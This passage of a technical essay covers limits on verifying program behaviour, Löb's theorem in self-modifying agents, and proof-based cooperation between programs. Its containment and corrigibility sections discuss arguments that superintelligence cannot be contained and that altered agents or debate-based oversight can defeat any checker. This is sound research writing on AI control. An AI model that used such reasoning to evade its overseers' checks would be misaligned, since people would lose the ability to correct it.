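| Confidentiality | Run M. If it halts, publish the secret. | If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run M and publish 0 if M halts. |
| Response | On request number n, run M for n steps. If it has halted by then, loop forever. Otherwise answer. | Run M. If it halts, answer. |

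A gatekeeper can therefore confirm every breach of a prohibition but can't confirm compliance in every case. For confidentiality and response, it can't confirm every breach or every case of compliance. A leak is easy to confirm when a program publishes 0 for one secret and 1 for the other. It is harder to confirm when the program publishes something for one secret and stays silent forever for the other, because a program that has been silent so far may still publish.

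Pérez-Acle also proves the general criterion behind the table. A group of programs defined only by visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a computer can generate a list of finite records such that every member matches at least one record, and any program that matches one is a member, whatever it does later. Compliance with a prohibition is not confirmable, because the program may break it at the next step. Answering every request is not confirmable either, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests. Answering a particular request is confirmable, because the answer is the evidence.

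This affects how one should word a commitment such as "I will not pay until I have published a receipt". With the weak "until" that Wooldridge uses for "refrain", a program that neither publishes nor pays keeps the commitment, but no finite record can show that it will go on doing neither. If the commitment also requires the program to publish the receipt, then once the receipt appears, a finite record shows whether the program kept the commitment for that input. Pérez-Acle recommends such wording to anyone who needs a guarantee that evidence can confirm.

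### The program that every rulebook misses

Every sound set of rules for proving programs safe misses some safe programs. It misses infinitely many, because if it missed only finitely many, we could add those as special cases and the set would be complete.

Pérez-Acle shows how to write one such program. It contains a copy of the rulebook's checking procedure and can reconstruct its own code using a standard technique from the logician Stephen Kleene. It searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept as evidence that the program itself is safe, and if it finds one, it does the forbidden act. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and do the forbidden act, so the rulebook would have certified something false. A sound rulebook therefore has no such certificate, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

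If a checking procedure is n bits long, the program written against it is n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks of 64 to 409 characters, and the added part was 938 to 949 characters long. No rulebook certified the program written against it, though none of the programs did the forbidden act in 100,000 steps.

Since we know the missing program is safe, we could add it to the rulebook. But the longer rulebook would miss another program built the same way. The argument also relies on the rulebook being sound. By Löb's theorem, the rulebook's own logic generally cannot prove this.

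### Time limits and finite memory

Real programs usually run under a time limit, which makes the question decidable. A checker can find out whether a program does the forbidden act within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that in the worst case no checker that is always right can be much faster.

For any such checker, there is a short program that runs the checker on the program's own code with the limit T. If the verdict is "permitted", the program does the forbidden act, and if the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. The verdict is therefore wrong whenever it arrives early enough for the program to act on it before the limit. On ordinary models of a computer, this means an always-correct checker must run for at least a constant fraction of T on this program. A checker that is much faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or none.

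An experiment tested eight checkers, each on programs written to defeat it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole limit was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched its text for the forbidden instruction, and one that tossed a coin.

A program with m bits of memory must eventually stop or repeat a state, so the question is decidable in principle for programs with finite memory. But because of the state explosion problem, in the worst case an always-correct checker needs a number of steps that grows like 2ᵐ and at least about as much memory as the programs it checks.

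### What happens with random programs

To see how often the difficulty arises, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and nearly all of these did the forbidden act early. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

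Longer tests didn't help with confidentiality. Tests of 64 steps or more wrongly failed between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the errors at two of the longer limits and found that all came from programs that publish the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two secrets, so one version has published more than the other wherever the test stops.

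The safety results are reassuring about accidents, but they are weak evidence about real software because nobody writes programs by picking instructions at random. Pérez-Acle also had to leave programs out of the error counts when none of the methods could establish their true behaviour, and those are probably the hardest ones. More importantly, it doesn't matter how rarely a random program gets past the gatekeeper if an author is trying to write one that does.

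### A list between "must" and "may"

A gatekeeper can be useful without determining whether every program keeps the rules. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit, because someone is entitled to run them, from those it may admit, because they keep the rules. The gatekeeper needs a list that includes every program it must admit and none that breaks the rules. If a procedure can decide whether any given program is on the list, the gatekeeper always reaches a decision and meets all its obligations, although it turns away some harmless programs.

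Suppose users are entitled only to programs that load a number and return it. The gatekeeper can recognise these programs from their text, and they all satisfy the three rules. If users are instead entitled to run every safe program, the gatekeeper would need a way to recognise all the safe programs and no others, which no general method can provide.

Several systems already work this way. The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs, called eBPF programs, only if a verifier can prove them safe, and it rejects some safe ones. Systems that use proof-carrying code accept only programs that come with proofs. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs its users' programs, limits the computation in each transaction, so the question covers finitely many steps instead of all future ones.

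A crude list can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a certain kind with three, four and five states. A list limited to models that contain no forbidden act anywhere included 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

### Containment and corrigibility

Some researchers have used the halting problem to argue that nobody can control advanced AI. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) consider a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. Because the program does harm only if the computation halts, a procedure that could decide whether any given program will harm people would also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure can exist. They conclude that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, is impossible in principle.

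That conclusion depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Under their definition, a control strategy must stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and must let it act otherwise. This is the case in which the gatekeeper has to admit every harmless program. Their result does not rule out a strategy that also blocks some harmless actions.

They also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any computation. That ability alone wouldn't make its conduct unpredictable in every respect. The seL4 kernel can run any application, yet in a suitable configuration its integrity theorem holds whatever the application computes, because the kernel controls access to memory. Harm to people is much harder to rule out than an unauthorised change to memory, because it doesn't correspond to any particular instruction that a kernel could block. This difficulty comes from writing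 the specification and is unrelated to the halting problem.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs a corrigible agent, one that lets people correct it or shut it down, with a provable bound on its chance of failing to do so. Nayebi then considers attackers who can change the agent's code. An attacker could make the agent run any program M and misbehave if M halts. No procedure can decide whether every program halts, so none can decide, for every altered agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi extends this result to oversight schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that people can judge them. Even a checker that could look up the outcome of any debate would fail if the agents it judged could look it up too.

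Nayebi states that a fast randomised procedure can decide whether an agent has zero probability of misbehaving within a limited number of steps. This is easy if neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, because one can run them and see. If the agent makes random choices, the claim seems too strong. Suppose an agent guesses a solution to a logic puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is right. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast test for zero probability would therefore be a fast way to find out whether any such puzzle has a solution, and most computer scientists think no such way exists. Running the agent many times can show that misbehaviour is unlikely, but would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-trillion chance of it.

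### From every program to this program

Designers can still prove that some programs will keep their commitments, even though no method works for all programs. A universal checker must handle every program anyone might write, including programs written to defeat it. A designer needs a proof for only one program and can choose which one. The eight-line program, seL4 and xv6 all have proofs, although no method handles every program that people could write in the same languages.

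Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI, but accepts that one can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The paper focuses on what Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. It also quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

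*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests how designers could use this freedom. They would start with a finite set of components proved to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many programs, all proved to have that property. They would also make every system stop after a fixed number of steps, because an agent that runs a language model in a loop may never stop, even though the model always finishes computing its next word.

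Even if a program is guaranteed to halt, questions about its behavior can be undecidable. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it outputs 0 for every n exactly when M never halts, so no procedure can decide for every M whether the output is always 0. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem in their simplest case by fixing the length of the input. An input of L bits has only 2ᴸ possible values, so one could in principle check them all, though usually not in practice.

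The best objection to relying on the designer's freedom is that people don't choose AI systems for being easy to prove things about. Alfonseca and colleagues think restricted classes of programs are useless for containing a superintelligence, which would have to take in the state of the world and work on problems such as epidemics and poverty. Nayebi also thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents. The designer of a learning system chooses the training procedure, which then sets the weights to do well on the data, whether or not this makes a proof easier.

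This objection is strong, but it isn't about undecidability. A neural network of fixed size with inputs of fixed length performs a fixed number of operations, so questions about its outputs are decidable, though answering them sometimes takes an enormous amount of computation. Großmann (2026) doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, but acknowledges in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that the known limits on verification are worst-case results and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

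In practice, ordinary programs differ from trained ones because the people who write them know why they work. Whoever wrote the eight-line program knew why x would be 7 when the announcement came, and the invariant states that reason in a form a machine can check. MIT wrote xv6 for teaching rather than verification, but writing it for students to understand probably helped the people who later wrote its specifications. When training has set billions of weights, nobody starts out knowing why the resulting program works, and we can't infer from the halting problem whether there is such a reason to find.

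## Can a program prove that it, or its successor, will keep a commitment?

In the proofs so far, a person or a separate tool examined the program from outside. A program that chooses its own replacement may have to examine that replacement itself. If the escrow program installs a new version of itself during a sale, the buyer's money is safe only if the new version also waits for the courier. The new version may later install another, so it must also choose its replacements well.

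*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a post by the forum user cousin_it, reduces this to a toy problem. A program faces only two kinds of question:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program. Do you accept it as your successor?

The program must accept chocolate whenever someone offers it some. It may hand over to a successor, which may do the same. Call a program good if it accepts chocolate and no chain of accepted successors starting with it ever reaches one that refuses chocolate. Goodness is a safety property. A program that accepts chocolate but no successors is good, and the proof is trivial. The problem is to write a good program that also accepts a wide range of successors, including improved versions of itself.

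### The natural rule

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) starts with the obvious rule, which is that the program, X, always accepts chocolate and accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is good. The proofs are in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

If T is sound, X is good. Every successor it accepts is provably good and therefore good, and X itself accepts chocolate.

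Suppose someone offers X its own source code. X looks for a proof in T that X is good. The argument just given isn't enough, because it assumes that T is sound, and T would have to prove that as well. Since X accepts exactly the programs that T proves good, T has to prove that, for every program Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good. No consistent theory of this kind can prove this, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

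### Löb's theorem

Let φ be any statement. Löb's theorem is that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. So unless T proves φ, it cannot prove that a proof of φ in T would be correct.

The proof relies on the fact that a theory with enough arithmetic can describe its own proofs, because one can code proofs as numbers and check them by calculation. So whenever T proves something, T also proves that it does. By a technique due to Kurt Gödel, one can also write a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ". The proof then takes five steps:

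1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ", because that is equivalent to L. T also proves "T proves L", because it can check the proof. From these two statements, T proves φ.
2. Step 1 uses only elementary facts about proofs, so one can carry it out inside T. T therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Together with step 2, this means that T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
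4. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves "T proves L". Together with step 3, this means that T proves φ.

When φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that if T proves its own consistency, then T also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why the program rejects its own copy

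Let R be a program that refuses chocolate. If T could prove that X is good, it could prove in particular "if T proves that R is good, then R is good". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that R is good. But because R refuses chocolate, T also proves that R isn't good, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it can't prove that X is good, and X rejects its own copy.

X also rejects any other program that accepts every successor that T proves good, even if it finds proofs a thousand times faster. Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't solve the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded proofs.

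Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released as an early draft. A design "tiles" if its properties repeat from one version to the next, like tiles across a floor.

X can't avoid the obstacle by working out in advance every answer its successor will give, because an improved successor is useful for finding answers that X can't. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its builders couldn't predict its moves, so they relied on a more abstract belief, based on how it searched, that its moves would tend towards winning. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this kind of reasoning. In the chocolate problem, such reasoning means proving something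 about every program the successor might accept, without having a list of them.

The obstacle doesn't make X unreliable. If T is sound, X is committed to accepting chocolate through every chain of successors, even though the proof is missing. T can prove that X is good if T's proofs of goodness are correct, which is most of what a buyer would want. Someone who already trusts T can then conclude that X is good. People who rely on seL4 similarly assume that the logic behind its proofs is consistent. X can't rely on such an assumption because it acts only on what T proves.

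### A ladder of theories

One could give the program the missing assumption as an axiom. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom "for every program Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good". Let X₁ follow the same rule as X but look for proofs in T₁. X₁ accepts X because the new axiom supplies the assumption missing from the proof. X₁ still rejects its own copy, since Löb's theorem also applies to T₁. Adding the corresponding axiom about T₁ gives T₂, and X₂, which looks for proofs in T₂, accepts both X₁ and X.

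Each handover between these programs goes down at least one rung. A chain that starts with X₅ can make at most five handovers before it reaches X, which accepts none of these programs as a successor. A rung can be added above all the numbered ones, with a theory that includes all their axioms. The program on that rung can hand over to X₁₀ or X₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, so its chains have no fixed maximum length, but its choice of successor limits how many handovers can follow. Logicians can extend the ladder further with the infinite ordinals, which continue the counting beyond the whole numbers. But no sequence of ordinals goes down forever, so every chain still ends. Each successor also has a weaker theory than the program it replaces, which is a drawback if successors are meant to be improvements.

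Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, lets every program in a chain use the same theory. The theory has a symbol κ for a whole number whose value no axiom fixes, and a program accepts a successor if it can prove that the first κ programs in any chain from that successor accept chocolate. Under an extra axiom, whatever the theory proves about κ is also true of κ − 1, provided κ isn't 0. To approve its own copy, the program has to show that the copy accepts chocolate and that each successor the copy accepts is safe for κ − 1 programs. The second part follows from the axiom, because the copy accepts only successors it can prove safe for κ programs. We can prove from outside the theory that the argument works for every value of κ, so no chain ever reaches a refusal, but the theory proves only the statement about κ.

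### Comparing a successor with its predecessor

Wei Dai proposed a simpler rule, described in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y always accepts chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept. A copy of X passes easily because it accepts exactly the same successors as X. If Peano arithmetic is sound, X would have accepted every program in a chain of successors directly, so they all accept chocolate.

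The disadvantage is that the set of acceptable successors can never grow. An improved program that accepted good successors that X had missed would fail the test because of that improvement.

### Payor's repair

Payor keeps the search for proofs but changes what must be proved. A program is well-behaved if it accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are well-behaved. The definition uses the term it defines, but only inside "T proves", where Gödel's technique for self-reference can handle it. A commenter on the post worried that many different properties might fit the definition, so that programs using different ones would reject each other, but then pointed out that, by Löb's theorem, all such properties are provably equivalent.

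The new program, P, always accepts chocolate, and it accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is well-behaved. To accept its own copy, it needs a proof that P is well-behaved. The change makes this easy:

| Rule | What T must prove, for every program Y, before the program accepts its own copy |
|---|---|
| The natural rule | If T proves that Y is good, then Y is good. |
| Payor's rule | If T proves that Y is well-behaved, then T proves that Y is well-behaved. |

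The second statement is trivially true, so P accepts its copy. Payor thinks the natural rule fails because a single proof of fixed length has to guarantee all later proofs, however long. Under the new rule, the program shows only that whenever it accepts a successor, a proof about that successor will exist.

This still requires trusting T. If T is sound, every successor in the chain is well-behaved and accepts chocolate. But T can't prove that P is good in the original sense, because the argument about R applies again. P has proved that each successor will come with a proof, and someone outside has to judge whether such proofs can be believed.

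P accepts X and every successor that X accepts, but it still rejects some reasonable programs. Payor's example is a program that accepts Y if T proves that *there is a proof* that Y is well-behaved. If T is sound, such a proof exists whenever T proves that it does, so the program is as reliable as P. But P would accept this program only if T proved that whenever T proves a proof exists, one does. By Löb's theorem, applying this requirement to R would mean that T proves its own inconsistency, which no sound theory does. For the same reason, P rejects a version of itself that uses T₁, although moving to a stronger theory is an obvious way to improve.

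Payor calls the repair "quite brittle" and notes that a commenter had the idea 13 years earlier. The repair works because the successor will search for a proof of its own, which gives the designer a place to insert another "T proves". If the successor chose its replacements less formally, there might be no such place.

### Keeping the checker fixed

Another approach lets a program change while the check on its changes stays the same. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that can modify its own workings only by submitting each change, with evidence, to a "gate". A person, a search procedure or a language model can propose the change, and, as with proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the proposer.

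Amin's working example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rule for applying functions. The gate requires a proof in Lean that the new rule preserves existing behaviour. It accepts a change that lets a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4), previously meaningless, evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The system can also modify the gate, but only through another gate one level up, and the Lean kernel that checks the proofs remains outside the system.

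With this approach, every successor in the chocolate problem, however remote, would have to pass the same gate, which admits only programs with a proof that they accept chocolate and can't bypass the gate. Nobody would have to prove that the successors' own rules for choosing replacements are sound, because the successors wouldn't make the final decision. People would still have to trust the gate, and they couldn't improve its logic without going outside the system.

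### Programs with uncertain beliefs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, which leaves no room for doubt. A program that works with probabilities could treat its later conclusions as very probably right without assuming they are all correct.

The best-developed theory of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The central requirement is that, if the probabilities are treated as market prices, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

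Logical inductors have a form of self-trust. As Payor describes it in the discussion, if an inductor is told that its future version assigns a statement probability p, its present probability for that statement also tends towards p. For example, if it is told that its future version assigns 99% probability to some successor being good, the present version should, in the long run, assign roughly 99% too.

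The theorem guarantees reliable probabilities only in the long run and gives no date by which they become reliable. This is a serious limitation, because early on they can be almost anything. The inductor also learns by finding out which of its estimates were wrong, but a program that hands control to a successor that refuses chocolate may no longer be there to learn from the mistake.

Moving from beliefs to actions is harder still. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers by Abram Demski, mentions a limited result by Sam Eisenstat for agents that use logical induction. Such an agent can learn to prefer its own choices to those of an alternative rule, but only for a fixed number of steps and only if it can quickly compute what the alternative would do, which excludes the most interesting successors. The result also requires the agent to judge correctly what would follow from actions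 it never takes, which it has little chance to learn about.

### Demski's programme

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximises expected utility has a motive to modify itself. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An agent that valued only chocolate would have a motive to rewrite its later answers if it expected to refuse chocolate.

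Many ways of making decisions create such motives. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay gains $45 on average. But an agent that considers only what it can still gain would refuse to pay after heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay. Updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

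In the simplest version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy all at once, meaning a response to every possible observation. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, a policy that includes self-modification is never better than one that behaves the same way without it. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already made all its decisions has no later decision to trust.

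Their main theorem therefore concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, suppose it must press a green or red button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for pressing green both times or $5 for pressing red both times. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. The theorem is that, under five assumptions, some of which exclude problems like this, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

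Two of the theorem's assumptions matter a great deal for the chocolate problem. The first is that each self-modification changes only one later response and can't lead to further self-modifications, so the theorem doesn't cover long chains of successors. The second is that the agent can estimate the value of its later best choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself may also still be indifferent, and the theorem doesn't rule out the change in that case.

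*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned manuscript, tries to relax the assumption about chess-like foresight. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. Under further conditions, this error shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. But the average can shrink to zero even if large errors keep happening, as long as they become rare enough, and a single handover to a program that refuses chocolate breaks the commitment.

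In January 2026, Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* reported a new paper, *Communication & Trust*, and called it an incremental improvement. The earlier work treated self-modifications as a special class of actions with known and certain effects. The new paper allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is more realistic for a machine whose hardware is part of the world. Demski now also asks when one logical inductor should trust another. *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, says one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other represents progress by AI.

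### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

AI researcher Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that a competent reasoner would handle successors without any special theory. It would treat whether a successor will keep accepting chocolate, for example, like any other uncertain question. If it estimates such things as well as people do, it will reach a reasonable answer and act on it. People have no axiom that their own reasoning is correct. They trust it as far as experience supports, much as they trust a wise colleague, and change their minds when they get new evidence.

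Small risks can add up over a long series of changes. Christiano answers that the series needn't be long, since ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient. With a 1% risk of failure at each of ten handovers, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. A commenter on Payor's post suggests requiring the risk to shrink at each step. If it started at 1% and halved every time, the total risk would stay below 2% even if the series never ended. Payor responds by asking what reason anyone has to trust the probabilities.

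MIRI defends its research on the grounds that the logical obstacle may be a symptom of a more general problem. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, published a reviewer's summary that describes MIRI as believing that whatever obstructs proofs will also obstruct practical reasoners that need to be robust. A response printed with the review says this "doesn't quite capture" MIRI's view. The results on uncertain agents give MIRI's defence some support, because the difficulty of trusting one's later judgment reappears there as an assumption about the accuracy of estimates. Christiano's argument makes a similar assumption by starting with a program that already estimates as well as people do.

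Still, Christiano seems right that Löb's theorem does not prevent sensible action under uncertainty. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski also reports losing interest in the Löbian approach, because results about probabilities seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. But a commitment in the sense used here allows no exceptions, so a 98% chance that every successor accepts chocolate does not qualify. A buyer might reasonably settle for 98% on a small purchase if there is some evidence for the figure.

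## Can two programs rely on proofs about each other's behaviour?

In many dealings, each side is willing to act only if the other will. Suppose a buyer's program and a seller's program trade once, at the same moment, with no escrow program between them. Each can send what it owes (cooperate) or keep it (defect). With the payoffs that Critch (2016) uses in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard example of failed cooperation:

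| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 2 each | buyer 0, seller 3 |
| Buyer defects | buyer 3, seller 0 | 1 each |

Defecting raises a program's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever the other program does. If neither can see how the other will act, each does best by defecting, so they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated. This can change if each program reads the other's source code before acting.

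### Cooperating with a copy

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two economists had the same idea in the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one owner submits any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the new program gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium because neither owner can do better by changing only their own program.

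CliqueBot's commitment is easy to prove but covers only exact copies of itself. If someone adds a comment to one copy, the two texts differ and both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. The same happens if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A buyer and a seller who have never met are unlikely to have identical software.

A program could instead run the other one to see what it does. But if both try this, each run starts another and neither finishes.

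### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Since a search for a proof might never end, Critch limits the search to proofs of at most k symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call this rule "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation" in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, and the program is now known as DupocBot.

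If the other program always cooperates, a short proof of this exists, and DupocBot will find it and cooperate as long as k is large enough. If the other program always defects, no such proof exists, so DupocBot defects.

When DupocBot meets its own copy, both cooperate for large k. This result is less obvious, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It might seem that both searches must therefore end without a proof and both programs defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and about 95% expected both programs to defect.

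### Why there is no regress

Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". The code shows that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. By Löb's theorem, p(k) is provable whenever an implication of this form is, but the theorem does not account for the length of proofs, so Critch proved a version that counts symbols.

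Suppose a theory proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. By the length-bounded theorem, if f(k) grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, the theory also proves that p(k) is true for every k above a certain threshold. For DupocBot, f(k) is k.

The proof uses a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Here g(k) is a smaller limit than f(k), but it still grows faster than the logarithm of k. Critch gives a single proof, of fixed length, that ψ(k) holds for all large k. To get a proof for one particular k, we only have to fill in the number, which adds little length because even a billion has just ten digits. Once k is large enough, this proof fits within g(k) symbols, so p(k) follows. Because the argument covers all large values of k at once, we don't have to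 unroll "the first proves that the second proves that the first proves".

Löb's theorem was an obstacle for the program meant to approve its own copy as a successor, because that program had to trust *every* proof of goodness. DupocBot has to trust a proof of only one statement, and its own code makes that statement true as soon as DupocBot finds one.

The theorem can also lead to defection. By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", find a proof that they will both defect, and so they do. This happens even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot because it cooperates by default.

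Nobody has calculated how large k must be, and Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*. Searching for a proof by trying every string in turn would take time exponential in the proof's length, but Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could try the known proof first and finish almost at once. The traders could then exchange a proof instead of each searching for one, much as with proof-carrying code.

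### What DupocBot guarantees

If the proof system is sound, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that that program will cooperate. This holds for every k and doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. It also makes two cooperating copies a program equilibrium, since an owner who switches to a program that defects gets a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

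Critch argues that it is logically impossible for one copy of DupocBot to defect at the last moment, after the other has found its proof, and collect a payoff of 3. A program that would do this is a different program from DupocBot, and no sound proof system can prove that it cooperates. This assumes that each side runs the code it shows.

A buyer who uses DupocBot is therefore committed to paying only if the seller's program delivers, and anyone can prove this from the code. The buyer is not committed to paying whenever the seller's program delivers, because DupocBot defects against a program that always delivers if its code is too tangled for a proof of this to fit within k symbols.

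Critch proves that two programs with different code will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided the limit on proof length grows with the length of the other's code. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can even use different logics, as long as these share a core strong enough for the argument. Each program's own logic must also be sound, or the program may cooperate because it has proved, wrongly, that the other will.

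*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that four designs, including DupocBot, cooperate with one another if limits on proof length are ignored. One of the four doesn't use proofs. With a small probability it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it runs the other program and copies its action. The chance of cooperating immediately means that programs simulating each other eventually stop. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

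The proofs can also be about probabilities. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies with q set to 98% both cooperate at least 96% of the time.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs have the same code with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, which suggests an argument from symmetry. But the proof system might treat the two words differently, so that a fact about cooperation has a shorter proof than the matching fact about defection.

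Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues closed this gap in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) by building a system in which exchanging the words turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. If we exchange the words throughout the match, each program's code becomes the other's, and every action becomes its opposite. CupodBot must therefore do the opposite of DupocBot. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

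CupodBot cooperates here, but DupocBot can't find a proof that it will. CupodBot cooperates because its own search through all proofs of k symbols fails, and in this match, proving that the search will fail always takes more than k symbols.

The same difficulty affects other pairs. Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with a copy of itself. They settled 69, and the proof checker Lean 4 confirmed the results. The other nine depend on an open question in logic, which is roughly whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. A commitment that depends on failing to find something may therefore be true but require too long a proof to be practical.

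The Lean development has about 159,000 lines. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents running Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. About 96,000 of the lines are used to prove one fact about how long a proof must be to confirm, inside the system, that another proof is valid. Earlier work assumed that this length grows only in proportion to the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the two copies of DupocBot to cooperate.

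Their work also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and stated that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. In fact, for large k, the program defects against everyone. If it finds a proof of the quoted statement, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the whole statement trivially true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Even the inventors of these programs can misjudge their behaviour, which is a good reason to have a machine check such arguments.

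All these results come from reasoning about the programs. Duclaux and colleagues didn't run the proof searches, which would be impractical.

### Seeing only part of the code

A program's owner may not want to reveal all its code. To study this case, Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and gave each one only a list of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. The programs most similar to the real opponent got the highest probabilities. Similarity meant similar behaviour in one version and similar code in the other.

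The experiments varied two numbers. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. Caution is the total probability that a program requires on opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates. For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of code |
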